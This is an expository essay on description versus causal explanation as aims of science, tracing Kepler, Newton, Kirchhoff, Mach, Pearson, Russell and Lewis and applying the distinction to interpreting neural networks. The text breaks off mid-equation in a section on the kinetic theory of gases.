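# Description and Causal Explanation as Aims of Science, and What Follows for Explaining Neural Networks

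## Describing what happens and saying why

Description and causal explanation are two aims that scientists and philosophers have set for science. Scientists who describe look for regularities, patterns that hold across observed cases whether or not anyone knows their cause, and try to state them accurately and briefly. Those who explain causally look for what produces an outcome, and their explanations imply how the outcome would differ if that factor were different. Most working scientists do both. Descriptivism is the view that science should state regularities completely and simply and need not seek causes behind them. The German physicist Gustav Kirchhoff gave it a famous form in the 1870s, when he defined mechanics as the complete and simplest description of motions. Descriptivism's opponents think it would leave out much of what people want from science.

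The dispute now extends to artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image generators. Engineers can inspect every number in such a program and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Some researchers fit formulas to the performance of networks and others study their inner workings, but it is often unclear which of their results count as explanations. Planetary motion is an easier place to start, because both kinds of result exist for it and the mathematics is short.

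### A planet's year

In 1619 the astronomer Johannes Kepler published a rule that links the length of a planet's year to its distance from the Sun. The Bayerische Akademie der Wissenschaften's *The Planetary Laws* gives his wording: the periods of any two planets stand in "precisely the sesquialterate proportion of their mean distances", which means the ratio of the distances raised to the power 3/2. In modern notation,

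T² ∝ a³

where T is the period of the orbit and a is the planet's mean distance from the Sun. With T in Earth years and a in multiples of the Earth's distance, the two sides are simply equal. Williams (2007), in *Mars Fact Sheet*, a NASA table, puts Mars at 1.524 times the Earth's distance. The cube of 1.524 is 3.540, and the square root of that is 1.881. The measured period in the same table is 1.881 Earth years.

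That is a prediction, meaning a statement about one quantity that is derived from others and that observation can support or refute. Making it doesn't require knowing a cause. The rule works just as well for Uranus, which nobody had identified as a planet until 1781. Kepler wanted more than rules, and he appealed to physical principles as well as observations to argue that orbits are ellipses, so "descriptive" fits his formula better than his aims.

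By the 1680s members of the Royal Society in London were asking what would cause orbits like Kepler's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton's Philosophy* recounts that in 1684 Edmond Halley asked Isaac Newton what curve a planet would follow if the Sun attracted it with a force that weakened as the square of the distance. Newton replied at once that it would be an ellipse, and the paper he sent in support grew into the *Principia*.

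The link to Kepler's rule takes two lines if the orbit is a circle. The Sun, of mass M, pulls on a planet of mass m with a force GMm/a², where G is a constant of nature. Keeping the planet on its circle takes a force of 4π²ma/T². Setting the two equal, the planet's mass cancels and

T² = 4π²a³ / GM.

Newton's theory keeps Kepler's rule, but the constant of proportionality now depends on the combined mass of the Sun and the planet. OpenStax's *Newton's Universal Law of Gravitation* explains that Kepler could not have noticed the planet's contribution, because every planet is so much lighter than the Sun that the combined mass hardly varies from one planet to the next.

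With the mass in the formula, an astronomer can answer questions that Kepler's rule does not cover. Around a star of twice the Sun's mass, an orbit the size of Mars's would take 1.881 years divided by the square root of two, or about 1.33 years. The astronomer can also calculate a star's mass from an orbit. In an OpenStax example, a planet circles its star at the Earth's distance in 0.71 years, so the star has two solar masses. Jupiter's moons follow Kepler's rule with a different constant, and Soper, in *Newton's Results for the orbits of the planets*, notes that their motions reveal Jupiter's mass. Someone who knew only Kepler's rule would have no way to relate this constant to the one for the planets.

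The square root of two applies only when comparing orbits of the same size. Suppose instead that something doubled the Sun's mass overnight and disturbed nothing else. The Earth would then be moving too slowly to stay in its old orbit. The University of Illinois Physics Van's *Sun Putting on Some Weight* (2007) describes the new orbit as an ellipse that reaches out to our present distance but lies mostly closer in. By Newton's equations, the mean distance would be two thirds of today's and the year would last about 141 days, whereas dividing by the square root of two gives 258. Both figures are right, but they answer different questions. An intervention is a change that someone makes to one variable from outside, leaving the rest of the system to respond. In the overnight case the size of the orbit also responds, so the causal question has no definite answer until the person asking it has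 settled what stays fixed, and the same is true of causal questions in general.

Kepler's rule covers some changes. If something moved Mars into a circular orbit at twice its present distance from the sun, the rule would correctly give the length of its new year. Newton's theory covers more changes, and it identifies the sun's mass as a cause of the year's length, in the everyday sense that changing the mass would change how long the year is.

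"Law" has a less settled meaning. Scientists apply the word to both Kepler's formula and Newton's, while philosophers usually want a law to be more than a pattern that happens to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* illustrates the difficulty with two examples. No sphere of gold is a mile across, and no sphere of uranium is either. The statement about gold is true by accident, since anyone with enough gold could make such a sphere. The statement about uranium looks like a law, because that much uranium would set off a chain reaction long before the sphere was finished. Kepler's ellipses are closer to the gold example by this standard, because they presuppose that the planets happen to have negligible mass beside the Sun, as the encyclopedia article *Laws, Scientific* observes.

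### Where Newton stopped

Newton's theory explains Kepler's rule but not gravity itself, as Newton acknowledged. In the *Principia*, he introduced forces as mathematical quantities, "without considering their physical causes and seats" (quoted in Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Lecture Notes*). In the *General Scholium*, an appendix to the second edition of 1713, he wrote that he had accounted for the motions of the heavens and the tides by gravity but had "not yet assign'd the cause of this power". He had been unable to find that cause from the phenomena, and he wrote, "I frame no hypotheses". Newton did speculate elsewhere about an ether that might produce gravity, but on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, he refused to treat such a guess as established.

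The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought the gap disqualified Newton's theory. He held that bodies act on one another only by contact, and he accused Newton of bringing back the "occult qualities" of medieval philosophy, hidden powers that name an effect without making it intelligible. The same theory can therefore count as an explanation of one thing and a description of another. Newton's theory explains the orbits by giving the inverse-square force as their cause, but it only describes the force itself, stating exactly how masses attract without saying what makes them do so.

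A descriptivist can reply that Newton's law may be only a better rule of Kepler's kind, a single formula covering planets, moons and falling apples, and that the doubled Sun is just another entry in the table of stars. A defender of causes will answer that the formula matters because it shows which quantity people would have to change. Both sides agree on every number, so the orbits alone cannot settle the disagreement.

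### Aim, knowledge and existence

Newton's passage touches on three questions that people often confuse: what science should aim at, what anyone can know, and what exists. On the first, he wrote that "to us it is enough" that gravity acts according to the stated laws and accounts for the motions. On the second, he said he had not managed to discover the cause of gravity. On the third, he insisted that gravity "does really exist".

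Whether a law or cause exists, whether we can discover it, and whether science should look for it are separate questions. John Locke, Newton's friend, accepted from experience that distant bodies attract one another, but held that no human mind could conceive how they do it. Leibniz would not settle for a law without an intelligible mechanism, and proposed a fluid that carries the planets round. In the twentieth century, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen denied that laws of nature exist, but physicists can accept his view and still use their equations. Gravity may have a cause even if nobody can find it, and finding it may not be worth the effort if a good description already serves the purpose.

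The hard part of explaining planetary motion was getting the knowledge, because Newton could not observe the mechanism behind gravity. Neural networks are a stranger case because we can inspect everything inside them.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its basic part, the unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. If a unit has weights 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give the sum 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. A common rule keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so the unit's output, called its activation, is 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give a sum of −2 and an activation of 0. The activations vary from one input to the next while the weights stay the same. Engineers arrange units in layers, so that each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs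 and the last layer gives the answer. In a language model, that answer is a score for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next.

Nobody picks the weights by hand. Training begins with random weights and a set of examples. A program measures the network's error on the examples, works out for each weight which direction of change would reduce the error, and moves every weight a small step that way:

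θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L is the error (usually called the loss), ∇L is the gradient of L (the list of its slopes, one for each weight), and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step many times.

Most language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each word or piece of a word in the text, and its attention heads carry information from one list to another. For a given word, a head computes a score for that word and each one before it, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes in information from those words in those proportions. In "Mary put the cup on the shelf and then she left", a head working on "she" might give most of the total to "Mary". A layer contains many heads and also ordinary units.

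### What is left to explain

Anyone who has the model's files can inspect every quantity in this account, though companies keep many of those files secret for commercial reasons. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value. They also know the exact equation by which a network changes during training, whereas researchers studying most other complex systems have to infer such equations.

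Researchers can also change a network easily, whereas astronomers cannot double the Sun's mass. To find out what one weight does, a researcher can set it to zero, run the network again on the same input and compare the results. We therefore already have a complete low-level description of the network. It is also causal, at least in the sense that sufficed for Newton, because it gives the result of any particular change. People who are still trying to explain neural networks want something more than this description.

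Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. A network has an enormous number of parts that interact nonlinearly, and its training data are hard to describe simply. They add that a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world and of little use. Running the network settles little by itself. A model that distinguishes 50,000 word-pieces can receive about 10⁹⁴ different inputs of twenty pieces each, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Someone who wants to know whether the model will ever give a certain kind of answer therefore cannot try them all.

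An explanation could cover inputs nobody has run. It might also apply to a second network, trained from different random weights, that behaves like the first even though almost none of their numbers match. And an engineer could use it to work out which change would have a desired effect, whereas the raw file only allows repeated guessing. A good description could do some of this too. Simon and colleagues group scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a network's error to its size, data or amount of computation, with the laws of Kepler and Boyle. Engineers can use such a formula to forecast the error of a network they have not yet built.

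The right level for an explanation depends partly on who is asking. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, borrow an example from biology. Biologists can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a basic step in one account and explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels in another. The paper argues that no single level counts as the mechanism more than the others do. If that is right, Newton's position on gravity was less odd than Leibniz made out.

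### Inside is not the same as causal

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and they often contrast this study of "inner" workings with tests of outward behaviour. Williams and colleagues call the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural approaches misleading, since behaviour both sets the problem and helps to rule out proposed mechanisms. Studies of a network's internals and studies of its behaviour can each yield either descriptions or causal explanations.

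| | Descriptive | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside** | Record how accuracy on sums falls as the numbers get longer | Change one word of a prompt and compare the answers |
| **Inside** | Find that activations reveal whether a sentence's subject is plural | Zero an attention head and check whether verbs still agree with their subjects |

Finding that researchers can tell from a network's activations whether a word is plural is the case most likely to mislead, because it seems to show how the network works, but the network may not use that information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. It describes the same gap between information present and information used in the human brain. Researchers can read the category of a seen object from activity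 across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people sort the objects.

Researchers can run a proper experiment using only prompts. Suppose a researcher gives a model several hundred job applications, each in two versions that differ only in the applicant's name, and the ratings differ consistently. The researcher has shown that the change of name caused the difference without examining the network's internals, but not which feature of the names mattered. The names may have suggested a sex or a nationality, or one may have been rarer in the training text. Interventions on internal parts have the same limit. Hu and colleagues note that removing a component can show that the behaviour depends on it while leaving several possible accounts of what it does, and that choosing among them takes further experiments for which the accounts predict different results.

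## Kirchhoff, Mach and the case for description

Newton left the cause of gravity open because he could not find it. In the 1870s a few physicists went further and argued that mechanics should stop looking for causes. In his 1876 textbook *Vorlesungen über mathematische Physik*, Kirchhoff gave mechanics the task of describing the motions that occur in nature "completely and in the simplest way". He explained that he wanted to state what happens, not to find its causes.

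Physicists already knew Kirchhoff for his laws of electric circuits and for developing, with the chemist Robert Bunsen, a way to identify elements by the light they give off. He was setting an aim for mechanics and took no side on whether causes exist.

### What Kirchhoff asked for

Kirchhoff gave his reason in the preface. Textbooks usually defined mechanics as the science of forces, and forces as causes that produce motions or strive to produce them. He granted that this definition had greatly helped mechanics develop and still helped beginners, who know pushes and pulls from daily life. But he thought nobody could free the ideas of "cause" and "striving" from obscurity. As evidence, he pointed to a long-running disagreement about the principle that a body left alone keeps moving in a straight line. Some physicists held that experience shows it, some called it an axiom, and others thought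 logic could prove it. They disagreed in the same way about the rule for adding two forces. He wanted to remove such obscurities from a subject whose deductions were otherwise so sharp, even if that meant giving mechanics a narrower task.

By a "complete" description, Kirchhoff meant one that leaves no question about the motions unanswered. The meaning of this requirement is not perfectly clear, although he said it was. Why an apple fell is a question about a motion, but his definition excludes it without answering it. Videira (2011), in *Kirchhoff e os fundamentos da mecânica*, notes that Kirchhoff never said what would count as an acceptable answer, and suspects that he meant a calculated number.

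Kirchhoff was more cautious about "simplest". People may disagree, he wrote, about which of two descriptions is the simpler, and a description that is undoubtedly the simplest today may give way to a simpler one as science develops. He thought the history of mechanics was full of examples, and he worked through one himself. Starting from Kepler's laws, he calculated how a planet at distance r from the Sun must be accelerating, and found an acceleration towards the Sun of

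(4π²a³ / T²) × 1/r².

Since a³/T² is the same for every planet, Newton could cover them all in a single sentence: planets accelerate towards the Sun in inverse proportion to the square of their distance from it. This reverses the usual derivation of Kepler's rule from Newton's force. Kirchhoff called Newton's sentence only another expression for the same thing, but a simpler one. More important, he added, it could lead Newton to a more general and more accurate law covering all the heavenly bodies.

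### How force stops being a cause

Kirchhoff started with only the ideas of space, time and matter. He derived a body's velocity from how its position changes over time, and its acceleration from how its velocity changes. He then gave acceleration a second name, "accelerating force", and said he would use the two names interchangeably.

His first example is a falling or thrown body, small enough to treat as a point and slow enough to ignore the air. Let z be the distance measured downwards, x and y the horizontal distances, and g the constant 9.8 metres per second per second. Then

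d²x/dt² = 0, d²y/dt² = 0, d²z/dt² = g.

Integrating twice gives the position at any time t:

x = a + a′t, y = b + b′t, z = c + c′t + ½gt².

Three of the six free constants give the body's starting position, and the other three give its starting velocity. People ordinarily say that a constant force, gravity, acts on the body vertically downwards. For Kirchhoff, that sentence is equivalent to the three equations at the top, and anyone who says it is not claiming that something is pulling the body.

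He could also have named the rate at which acceleration changes, and the rate at which that rate changes. He explained that he stopped at acceleration because experience shows that a body's acceleration depends on where it is and not on how it started. A stone dropped from a roof and one thrown down hard from it pass the same window at different speeds, but both accelerate at g. Physicists can therefore write a short rule for accelerations, whereas a rule for speeds would need an entry for every throw.

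The same procedure works for a spring. Suppose a block of one kilogram slides on a smooth table with a spring attached, and x is its distance in metres from the resting point. Observers find that it always swings according to

x = A cos(10t + φ),

where A and φ vary from run to run with the way someone sets the block going. Differentiating twice gives an acceleration of −100x, and A and φ have dropped out. A block of four kilograms on the same spring swings half as fast, as cos(5t + φ), and its acceleration is −25x. Now there are two rules for one spring. Multiplying each acceleration by the mass of its block merges them, because 1 × 100 and 4 × 25 are the same number:

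m × d²x/dt² = −100x.

"The force of the spring" is a name for the product on the left. Kirchhoff introduced mass and this second sense of force, "moving force", in his second lecture.

The Austrian physicist Ernst Mach had found a way to define mass by motions alone, without treating it as a hidden cause, a quantity of stuff that resists being moved. Gori and Guzzardi describe his method in the encyclopedia article *Ernst Mach*. Two bodies act on each other, and we measure their accelerations, which are in opposite directions. If body A accelerates at 6 metres per second per second and body B at 2, then B has, by definition, three times the mass of A.

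Kirchhoff faced a harder problem when several forces acted at once. When a lamp hangs still from a ceiling, physicists say that gravity pulls it down and the cord pulls it up with equal strength, but the lack of motion shows only that the two forces add up to zero. Forces of 1,000 units up and 1,000 down would fit equally well. Kirchhoff wrote that motion determines only the total, so all the separate forces but one can be chosen freely, and mechanics cannot completely define force. He thought this gap was harmless as long as physicists could translate every sentence about forces into equations. He kept the separate forces because experience had shown that they are often easier to state than their sum. For instance, the Moon's acceleration follows no short formula, but its attractions to the Earth and the Sun each follow the inverse-square rule.

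### The address of 1865

Eleven years earlier, Kirchhoff had given mechanics nearly the opposite task. In *Über das Ziel der Naturwissenschaften*, an address on the goal of the natural sciences given at Heidelberg in November 1865, he said that mechanics determines the motions of bodies when their causes are known. He defined force as the cause of a change in a body's motion and used the product of mass and acceleration as its measure. In his 1876 book he kept this product but dropped the idea of force as a cause.

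In the address, Kirchhoff also said that if we knew all the forces in nature and the state of all matter at one moment, mechanics would give us the state of matter at every later moment. He called finding those forces and that state the highest goal of science. The progress he described included gravitation, the poorly understood forces between neighbouring particles of matter, a weightless ether that carries light, and two electrical fluids. He held that the theorems of mechanics were as absolutely certain as those of geometry, which is very different from admitting that today's simplest description may not last.

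Videira knows of no public statement in which Kirchhoff explained why he had changed his mind. Unlike most of his German and Austrian colleagues, Kirchhoff wrote no philosophical essays or popular lectures, and Videira infers that he wanted to avoid arguments with philosophers, especially Hegelians. Videira also suggests that the new definition arose from teaching, since several physicists of the period reported that students struggled with the foundations of mechanics. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither has direct evidence. The complaint about obscurity in the book's preface is a justification for the definition, so Videira goes too far in saying that the book offers none. But Kirchhoff did not explain why this obscurity mattered to him in 1876 when it had not in 1865.

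In the address, Kirchhoff told his listeners that physicists had recently abandoned two supposed causes, a heat substance and a pair of magnetic fluids, and that some were already trying to do without electrical fluids. Seeing causes discarded so quickly may have given him reason to write a textbook that did not depend on them. This is also a guess, but it fits his decision to leave molecules out of the book and treat matter as filling space continuously, "as it seems to do".

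Other physicists soon adopted the definition, and Videira thinks Kirchhoff's prestige helped. Ludwig Boltzmann never accepted it. Heinrich Hertz wrote at length about the standards physicists should use to compare versions of mechanics, a subject Kirchhoff had passed over.

### Mach's economy of thought

Kirchhoff never said why anyone should want the simplest description. Mach wanted it because life is short and memory is limited. In *The Economical Nature of Physical Inquiry*, an 1882 address to the Academy of Sciences in Vienna, he traced science back to people who needed to pass on what they had learned. Describing a discovery saves others the trouble of making it again, and a shorter description saves both teacher and pupil trouble. "This is really all that natural laws are", he said of such abridged descriptions.

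One of his examples was refraction, the bending of light as it passes from one substance into another. In the second century the astronomer Ptolemy drew up a table for light entering water from air, with the angles measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. The law that replaced it in the seventeenth century is

sin α / sin β = n,

where α is the angle in air, β is the angle in water and n is a constant, about 1.33 for water.

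| Angle in air | Angle in water, Ptolemy | Angle in water, sine law |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 8° | 7.5° |
| 30° | 22.5° | 22.1° |
| 50° | 35° | 35.2° |
| 60° | 40.5° | 40.6° |
| 80° | 50° | 47.8° |

A student who remembers the law and the number 1.33 can work out the last column and the values for any angle in between, and needs only one new number for glass. Mach made the same point about Galileo's law of falling bodies, which makes a full table of falls unnecessary. In his view, such a law is only a condensed report of the facts and contains less than they do. The sine law gives the direction of the light but omits, for example, how much of it the surface reflects.

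Mach kept the word "explain". When people first study optics, he said, each discovery upsets the last. Light travels in straight lines, but water bends it. A constant describes the bending, but each colour needs its own. Adding light to light usually makes it brighter, but sometimes produces darkness. Eventually physicists recognise the same periodic process in all these cases and stop feeling lost. For Mach, that is what it means for a subject to be explained. He thought that someone who then asks "why?" is asking "where nothing remains to be understood".

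Mach treated causes in the same way. He thought "cause" and "effect" were names for the features of an event that stand out when we try to remember or reconstruct it. These features stand out less as the event becomes familiar. People new to steam say that heat causes its pressure, while engineers simply think of steam at a given temperature as having the corresponding pressure. Mach proposed to replace talk of causes with functional dependence, a relation in which the value of one quantity fixes the value of another, as in the engineers' table of temperatures and pressures. A functional relation need not have a direction. An engineer can use the table to find the pressure from the temperature or the temperature from the pressure.

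Mach also argued against causes on the ground that exactly like circumstances never recur, because "Nature exists once only". The usual principle that like causes have like effects therefore depends on a sameness that we supply by ignoring the differences between one case and the next.

Mach insisted that he had reached this position before Kirchhoff. Gori and Guzzardi report that Mach's 1872 essay on the conservation of energy already held that laws of nature have no "more real value than the aggregate of the individual facts", only an "economical value". In the English supplement *The Science of Mechanics*, Mach (1915) recalled that his ideas had at first met with little sympathy. By his reckoning, Kirchhoff's sentence appeared two years after his essay, and some people then decided that he must have misunderstood Kirchhoff. Mach objected that he could not have misunderstood a book that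 had not yet been published. The date on Kirchhoff's title page makes the gap four years, which strengthens Mach's claim to priority. But Kirchhoff's preface does not mention Mach, and their reasons differed. Kirchhoff wanted to remove an obscure word from mechanics, whereas Mach had a theory of what all knowledge is for.

Scholars still dispute how far Mach meant to go. Gori and Guzzardi describe two groups of interpreters. One stresses his view that concepts are tools people construct for their own purposes, and the other stresses his demand that theories depict the facts as faithfully as possible. Passages in his work support each reading. On either reading, he opposed convenient fictions, because a formula that is easy to remember but gives the wrong angles doesn't save any work.

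### Pearson's correlations

Mach's functions suit physics, where one quantity often determines another exactly. The English mathematician Karl Pearson took up the descriptive view in *The Grammar of Science* (1892), where he called a scientific law a kind of mental shorthand for the sequences of our sense impressions. He spent much of the next two decades extending this view to subjects with inexact relationships, such as the one between a father's height and his son's.

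His tool was the correlation coefficient, which he developed from work by Francis Galton. For pairs of measurements x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling one, and near 0 if a straight line is no help in predicting y from x. Pearson and Alice Lee calculated it for the heights of more than a thousand English fathers and sons, and in 1903 reported a correlation of about 0.5. Since heights vary about as much in one generation as in the next, a man ten centimetres taller than average will have sons who are, on average, about five centimetres taller than average. This prediction is useful and doesn't depend on any theory of inheritance.

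Pearson, who called cause and effect a fetish, came to regard causation as the limiting case in which correlation is perfect. He never found a perfect correlation in nature, so he concluded that correlation was the more fundamental idea, and he added a chapter on the insufficiency of causation to the 1911 edition of his book.

Pearson had also discovered one of the main difficulties with this view. In 1899 he showed that mixing two groups can create a correlation that neither group has. Suppose, with invented figures, that women's skulls in some collection are 17 or 18 centimetres long and 13 or 14 wide, in all four combinations equally often, and that men's are 19 or 20 long and 15 or 16 wide, also in equal combinations. Within each sex, the correlation between length and width is zero, but for all the skulls together it is 0.8. Pearson called such correlations spurious. Yet 0.8 is the correct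 figure for the whole collection, so a person who holds that science consists of accurate summaries needs some way to say what is wrong with it. Pearson could reasonably answer that a better description would list the sexes separately. But many correlations appear or disappear depending on how a collection is divided, and the formula for r can't be used to choose the division.

### Russell's case against causes

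Bertrand Russell gave the boldest version of the argument in "On the Notion of Cause" (1913). He called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" and wrote that the word "cause" never occurs in advanced sciences such as gravitational astronomy, although philosophers believed that every science looks for causes.

Part of Russell's case is that if a cause precedes its effect by an interval, something can always happen in that interval to prevent the effect. In his example, a man puts a penny in a slot machine, but an earthquake upsets the machine before his ticket comes out. To be certain of the effect, we would have to include in the cause everything nearby that might interfere. But the more we include, the less likely the whole set of conditions is to recur, and a law about something that happens once is of no use. Mach had reached a similar conclusion from the uniqueness of nature.

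The other part concerns the equations. Kirchhoff had written down the equations for three bodies moving under one another's gravity. Each body's acceleration at a given moment depends on where the other two are at that moment. No body in this system comes first, and in Russell's words "there is merely a formula". The formula also works equally well forwards and backwards in time. An astronomer who knows the positions and velocities of the planets tonight can calculate an eclipse a thousand years ago as readily as one a thousand years from now. If "determines" means only "allows us to calculate", then the future determines the past as much as the past determines the future. Most people think causes do not work like that, and Russell concluded that physicists have something other than causes.

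Russell was right about the equations he chose, but his claim about scientists' vocabulary was weaker. In 1970 the philosopher Patrick Suppes pointed out that physicists use "cause" and related words freely in their research papers. Nor does Russell's argument show that people can manage without causes. Nancy Cartwright argued in 1979 that people need causal knowledge to act effectively, and Russell later gave causal ideas a larger role in his account of knowledge. His argument does show that causes cannot be read directly from the equations.

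### Does "simplest" bring explanation back?

Suppose someone drops a stone and finds that it has fallen 4.9 metres after one second, 19.6 after two and 44.1 after three. The formula 4.9t² fits these figures. So does

4.9t² + t(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3),

because the extra term is zero at the start and at each of the three measurements. After four seconds the first formula gives 78.4 metres and the second 102.4. Everyone chooses the first. Mach can say why we prefer it, since it is easier to remember. He has more trouble saying why it goes on working. A stone has no reason to oblige people with poor memories.

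Ptolemy's table is a historical example of the same difficulty. From row to row of the full table, the angle in water rises by 7.5 degrees, then 7, then 6.5, with each step half a degree smaller than the last. This rule is simpler than the sine law for a reader who doesn't know what a sine is. The two rules agree to within half a degree across the middle of the range, but differ by more than two degrees at an angle of incidence of 80 degrees. Historians suspect that Ptolemy adjusted his measurements to make the pattern neater.

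Appealing to causes does little to fill the gap. An opponent of descriptivism may say that only causes can fill it, and that the first formula keeps working because gravity keeps pulling. But we have no better evidence that gravity will go on pulling tomorrow than that stones will go on falling by the same formula. David Hume made this point in the eighteenth century, and it counts against believers in causes as much as against Mach. Someone who prefers the simpler formula is betting that unobserved cases resemble observed ones in some way that short formulas can capture. This bet goes beyond any record of the facts, but it need not be a bet on causes.

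In another sense, the "simplest" description is also an explanation. The philosopher Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that scientists explain by reducing the number of facts that everyone has to accept without further reason. By that standard, Newton's one law explains Kepler's three, and Kirchhoff was explaining the planets' motions even though he said he was only describing them. Mach's account of optics also fits Friedman's idea well. A descriptivist who accepts this idea gives up very little, because it leaves only causal explanation outside science.

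### Could things have gone differently?

A description in Kirchhoff's style can answer some questions about what would have happened under different conditions. A stone thrown straight up at 10 metres per second rises 5.1 metres. If it had been thrown at 20 metres per second, it would have risen 20.4 metres. Both heights can be calculated from the same equations because the starting velocity is one of the free constants.

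Kirchhoff asked for a description of motions that occur in nature, but the faster throw never occurred. If he meant only motions that actually happen, his mechanics doesn't cover it. His practice suggests he meant that the equations also hold for throws nobody makes, which is more than a record of events could contain. Mach was more open about this, since he held that the purpose of science is to anticipate experience, and an anticipation is worth having only if it also covers things we might decide not to do.

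The hanging lamp is a more difficult case. Two accounts of the forces on it balance equally well, one with 9.8 units up and 9.8 down for each unit of mass, the other with 1,000 each way. No measurement of the lamp's motion while it hangs can tell them apart. Cutting the cord removes the upward force, and the lamp then falls with an acceleration of 9.8. This matches the downward force in the first account, while the one in the second is about a hundred times too large. Kirchhoff has a good reply. A lamp's fall is also a motion that occurs in nature, so a complete description will include the falls of all the lamps whose cords people have cut. Experiments are events like any others, and descriptivists can use their results.

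Scientists who aim to describe must be careful how they record their observations. A boiler's pressure gauge normally reads about two atmospheres when the steam inside is at 120 degrees, and an engineer with a table of such readings can work out either figure from the other. If someone bends the needle down by hand, the steam stays as hot as it was, so adding this reading to the table without comment would make the table unreliable. To keep it useful, they must note that a hand moved the needle and separate such cases from those in which the steam moved it. A description that includes these notes can give correct answers about what would have happened otherwise, but it is also hard to distinguish from a causal account.

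### Laws as the best summary

The most influential modern version of the descriptive view comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who took the idea from John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey and set it out in *Counterfactuals* (1973). Suppose we had a list of every particular fact in the history of the universe, past and future. We could organise these facts into many different systems, each with axioms from which other truths follow. A system that used the whole list as its axioms would leave nothing out but be far too long, while one with a single trivial axiom would be short but give almost no information about the world. For Lewis, the laws of nature are the generalisations that belong to whichever true system best balances simplicity with strength, which is how informative the system is about the world.

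Kirchhoff had demanded completeness first and simplicity second. Mach wrote as though the two always went together, speaking of "the completest possible presentment of facts with the least possible expenditure of thought" (quoted by Gori and Guzzardi). Lewis recognised that there is a trade-off between them. Data compression roughly illustrates this trade-off. A thousand measurements of refraction in water, each a pair of three-digit angles, take up 6,000 digits. With the sine law and the number 1.33, one can keep the 3,000 digits for the angles in air and calculate the rest, apart from small errors of measurement. The law is worth including because it is much shorter than the data it replaces. Lewis gave no formula for balancing completeness and simplicity.

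On Lewis's account, it is a law that no sphere of uranium is a mile across, but only an accident that no sphere of gold is. The uranium claim follows from nuclear physics, which any good summary of the world would include for many other reasons. The system would need an extra axiom to cover gold, which would make it longer and add only one unimportant fact. Lewis can therefore separate laws from accidents without supposing that laws govern anything.

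A stronger version of Kirchhoff's doubts about "simplest" applies to this account. Someone could define a word, "F", that applies to everything in our world and to nothing in any other possible world. "Everything is F" would then be a very short axiom that rules out every world except ours, so the account would rank it above all of physics. Lewis replied in 1983 that only systems written in terms of natural properties, such as mass and charge, may compete. This excludes "F", but someone must then say which properties are natural, and the list of facts alone does not settle that. He also admitted that standards of simplicity might vary from person to person, and hoped that one system would still come out best by any reasonable standard.

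Critics also object that a summary cannot explain what it summarises. If the planets' motions are part of what makes the law of gravitation a law, then it seems circular to explain those motions by the law. The philosopher Barry Loewer has answered that the facts explain why the law is a law, while the law explains the facts in a different sense, by connecting each one to a pattern that runs through all of them. This answer will probably satisfy those who think of explanation as unification, as Friedman did, but it will not satisfy those who expect a law to produce its instances.

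Lewis disagreed with Mach and Russell about causes. He used the laws to decide what would have happened in cases that never arose, by considering what happens in the possible worlds most like ours. He then used these judgments to define causation. To a first approximation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Lewis held that everything about our world depends on the arrangement of particular facts, and he thought that this arrangement makes many statements about causes true.

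## Atoms and the case against description alone

Lewis could find causes among patterns because he started from every fact in the history of the universe. Physicists in the 1890s had far fewer facts, and the causes they argued about were atoms, which nobody could see. Kirchhoff held that mechanics needed only a complete and simple description. On that view, physicists could make do with laws for the heat, pressure and flow they measured. But if they were looking for causes, atoms were the most promising candidates, because the same particles might account for all three.

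### Energy instead of atoms

The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the mathematician Georg Helm wanted to do without atoms. Their programme, energetics, treated energy as the basic quantity and tried to derive the laws of physics and chemistry from how energy changes form. They noticed that each form of energy is a product of two factors. The work of an expanding gas is its pressure times its change in volume, and electrical work is voltage times charge. In a slow, reversible change, heat is temperature times the change in entropy. The first factor in each pair is an intensity, and differences in intensity drive the change, as when heat flows from a hot body to a cold one. The energeticists hoped that one set of rules for these factors would cover all of physics and chemistry.

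The French physicist Pierre Duhem also favoured energetics, but his main argument concerned explanation. Videira reports that Duhem assigned explanation to metaphysics, which he respected as long as it stayed out of science. In his 1906 book on the aim of physical theory, Duhem defined a theory as a system of mathematical propositions that represents a group of experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible. He took explanation to mean stripping away appearances to show the reality beneath. Physicists who attempted that would first have to agree on what reality consists of, and followers of Aristotle, Descartes and Newton never had. Duhem thought that a good theory comes to sort laws in a way that reflects a real order, and he took successful predictions as a sign of this, but he denied that physics could show what the order consists of.

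Both sides in the dispute over atoms referred to unobservable things, since energy is no easier to see than an atom. *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* (van Fraassen, 2008) uses this fact against the common account that the dispute was about whether science may mention such things. Each side challenged the other to connect its unobservable quantities to measurements.

### Why caution looked sensible

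The kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a crowd of flying molecules, had trouble meeting that challenge. For one mole of a gas (28 grams, in the case of nitrogen) it gives

pV = ⅓Nms²,

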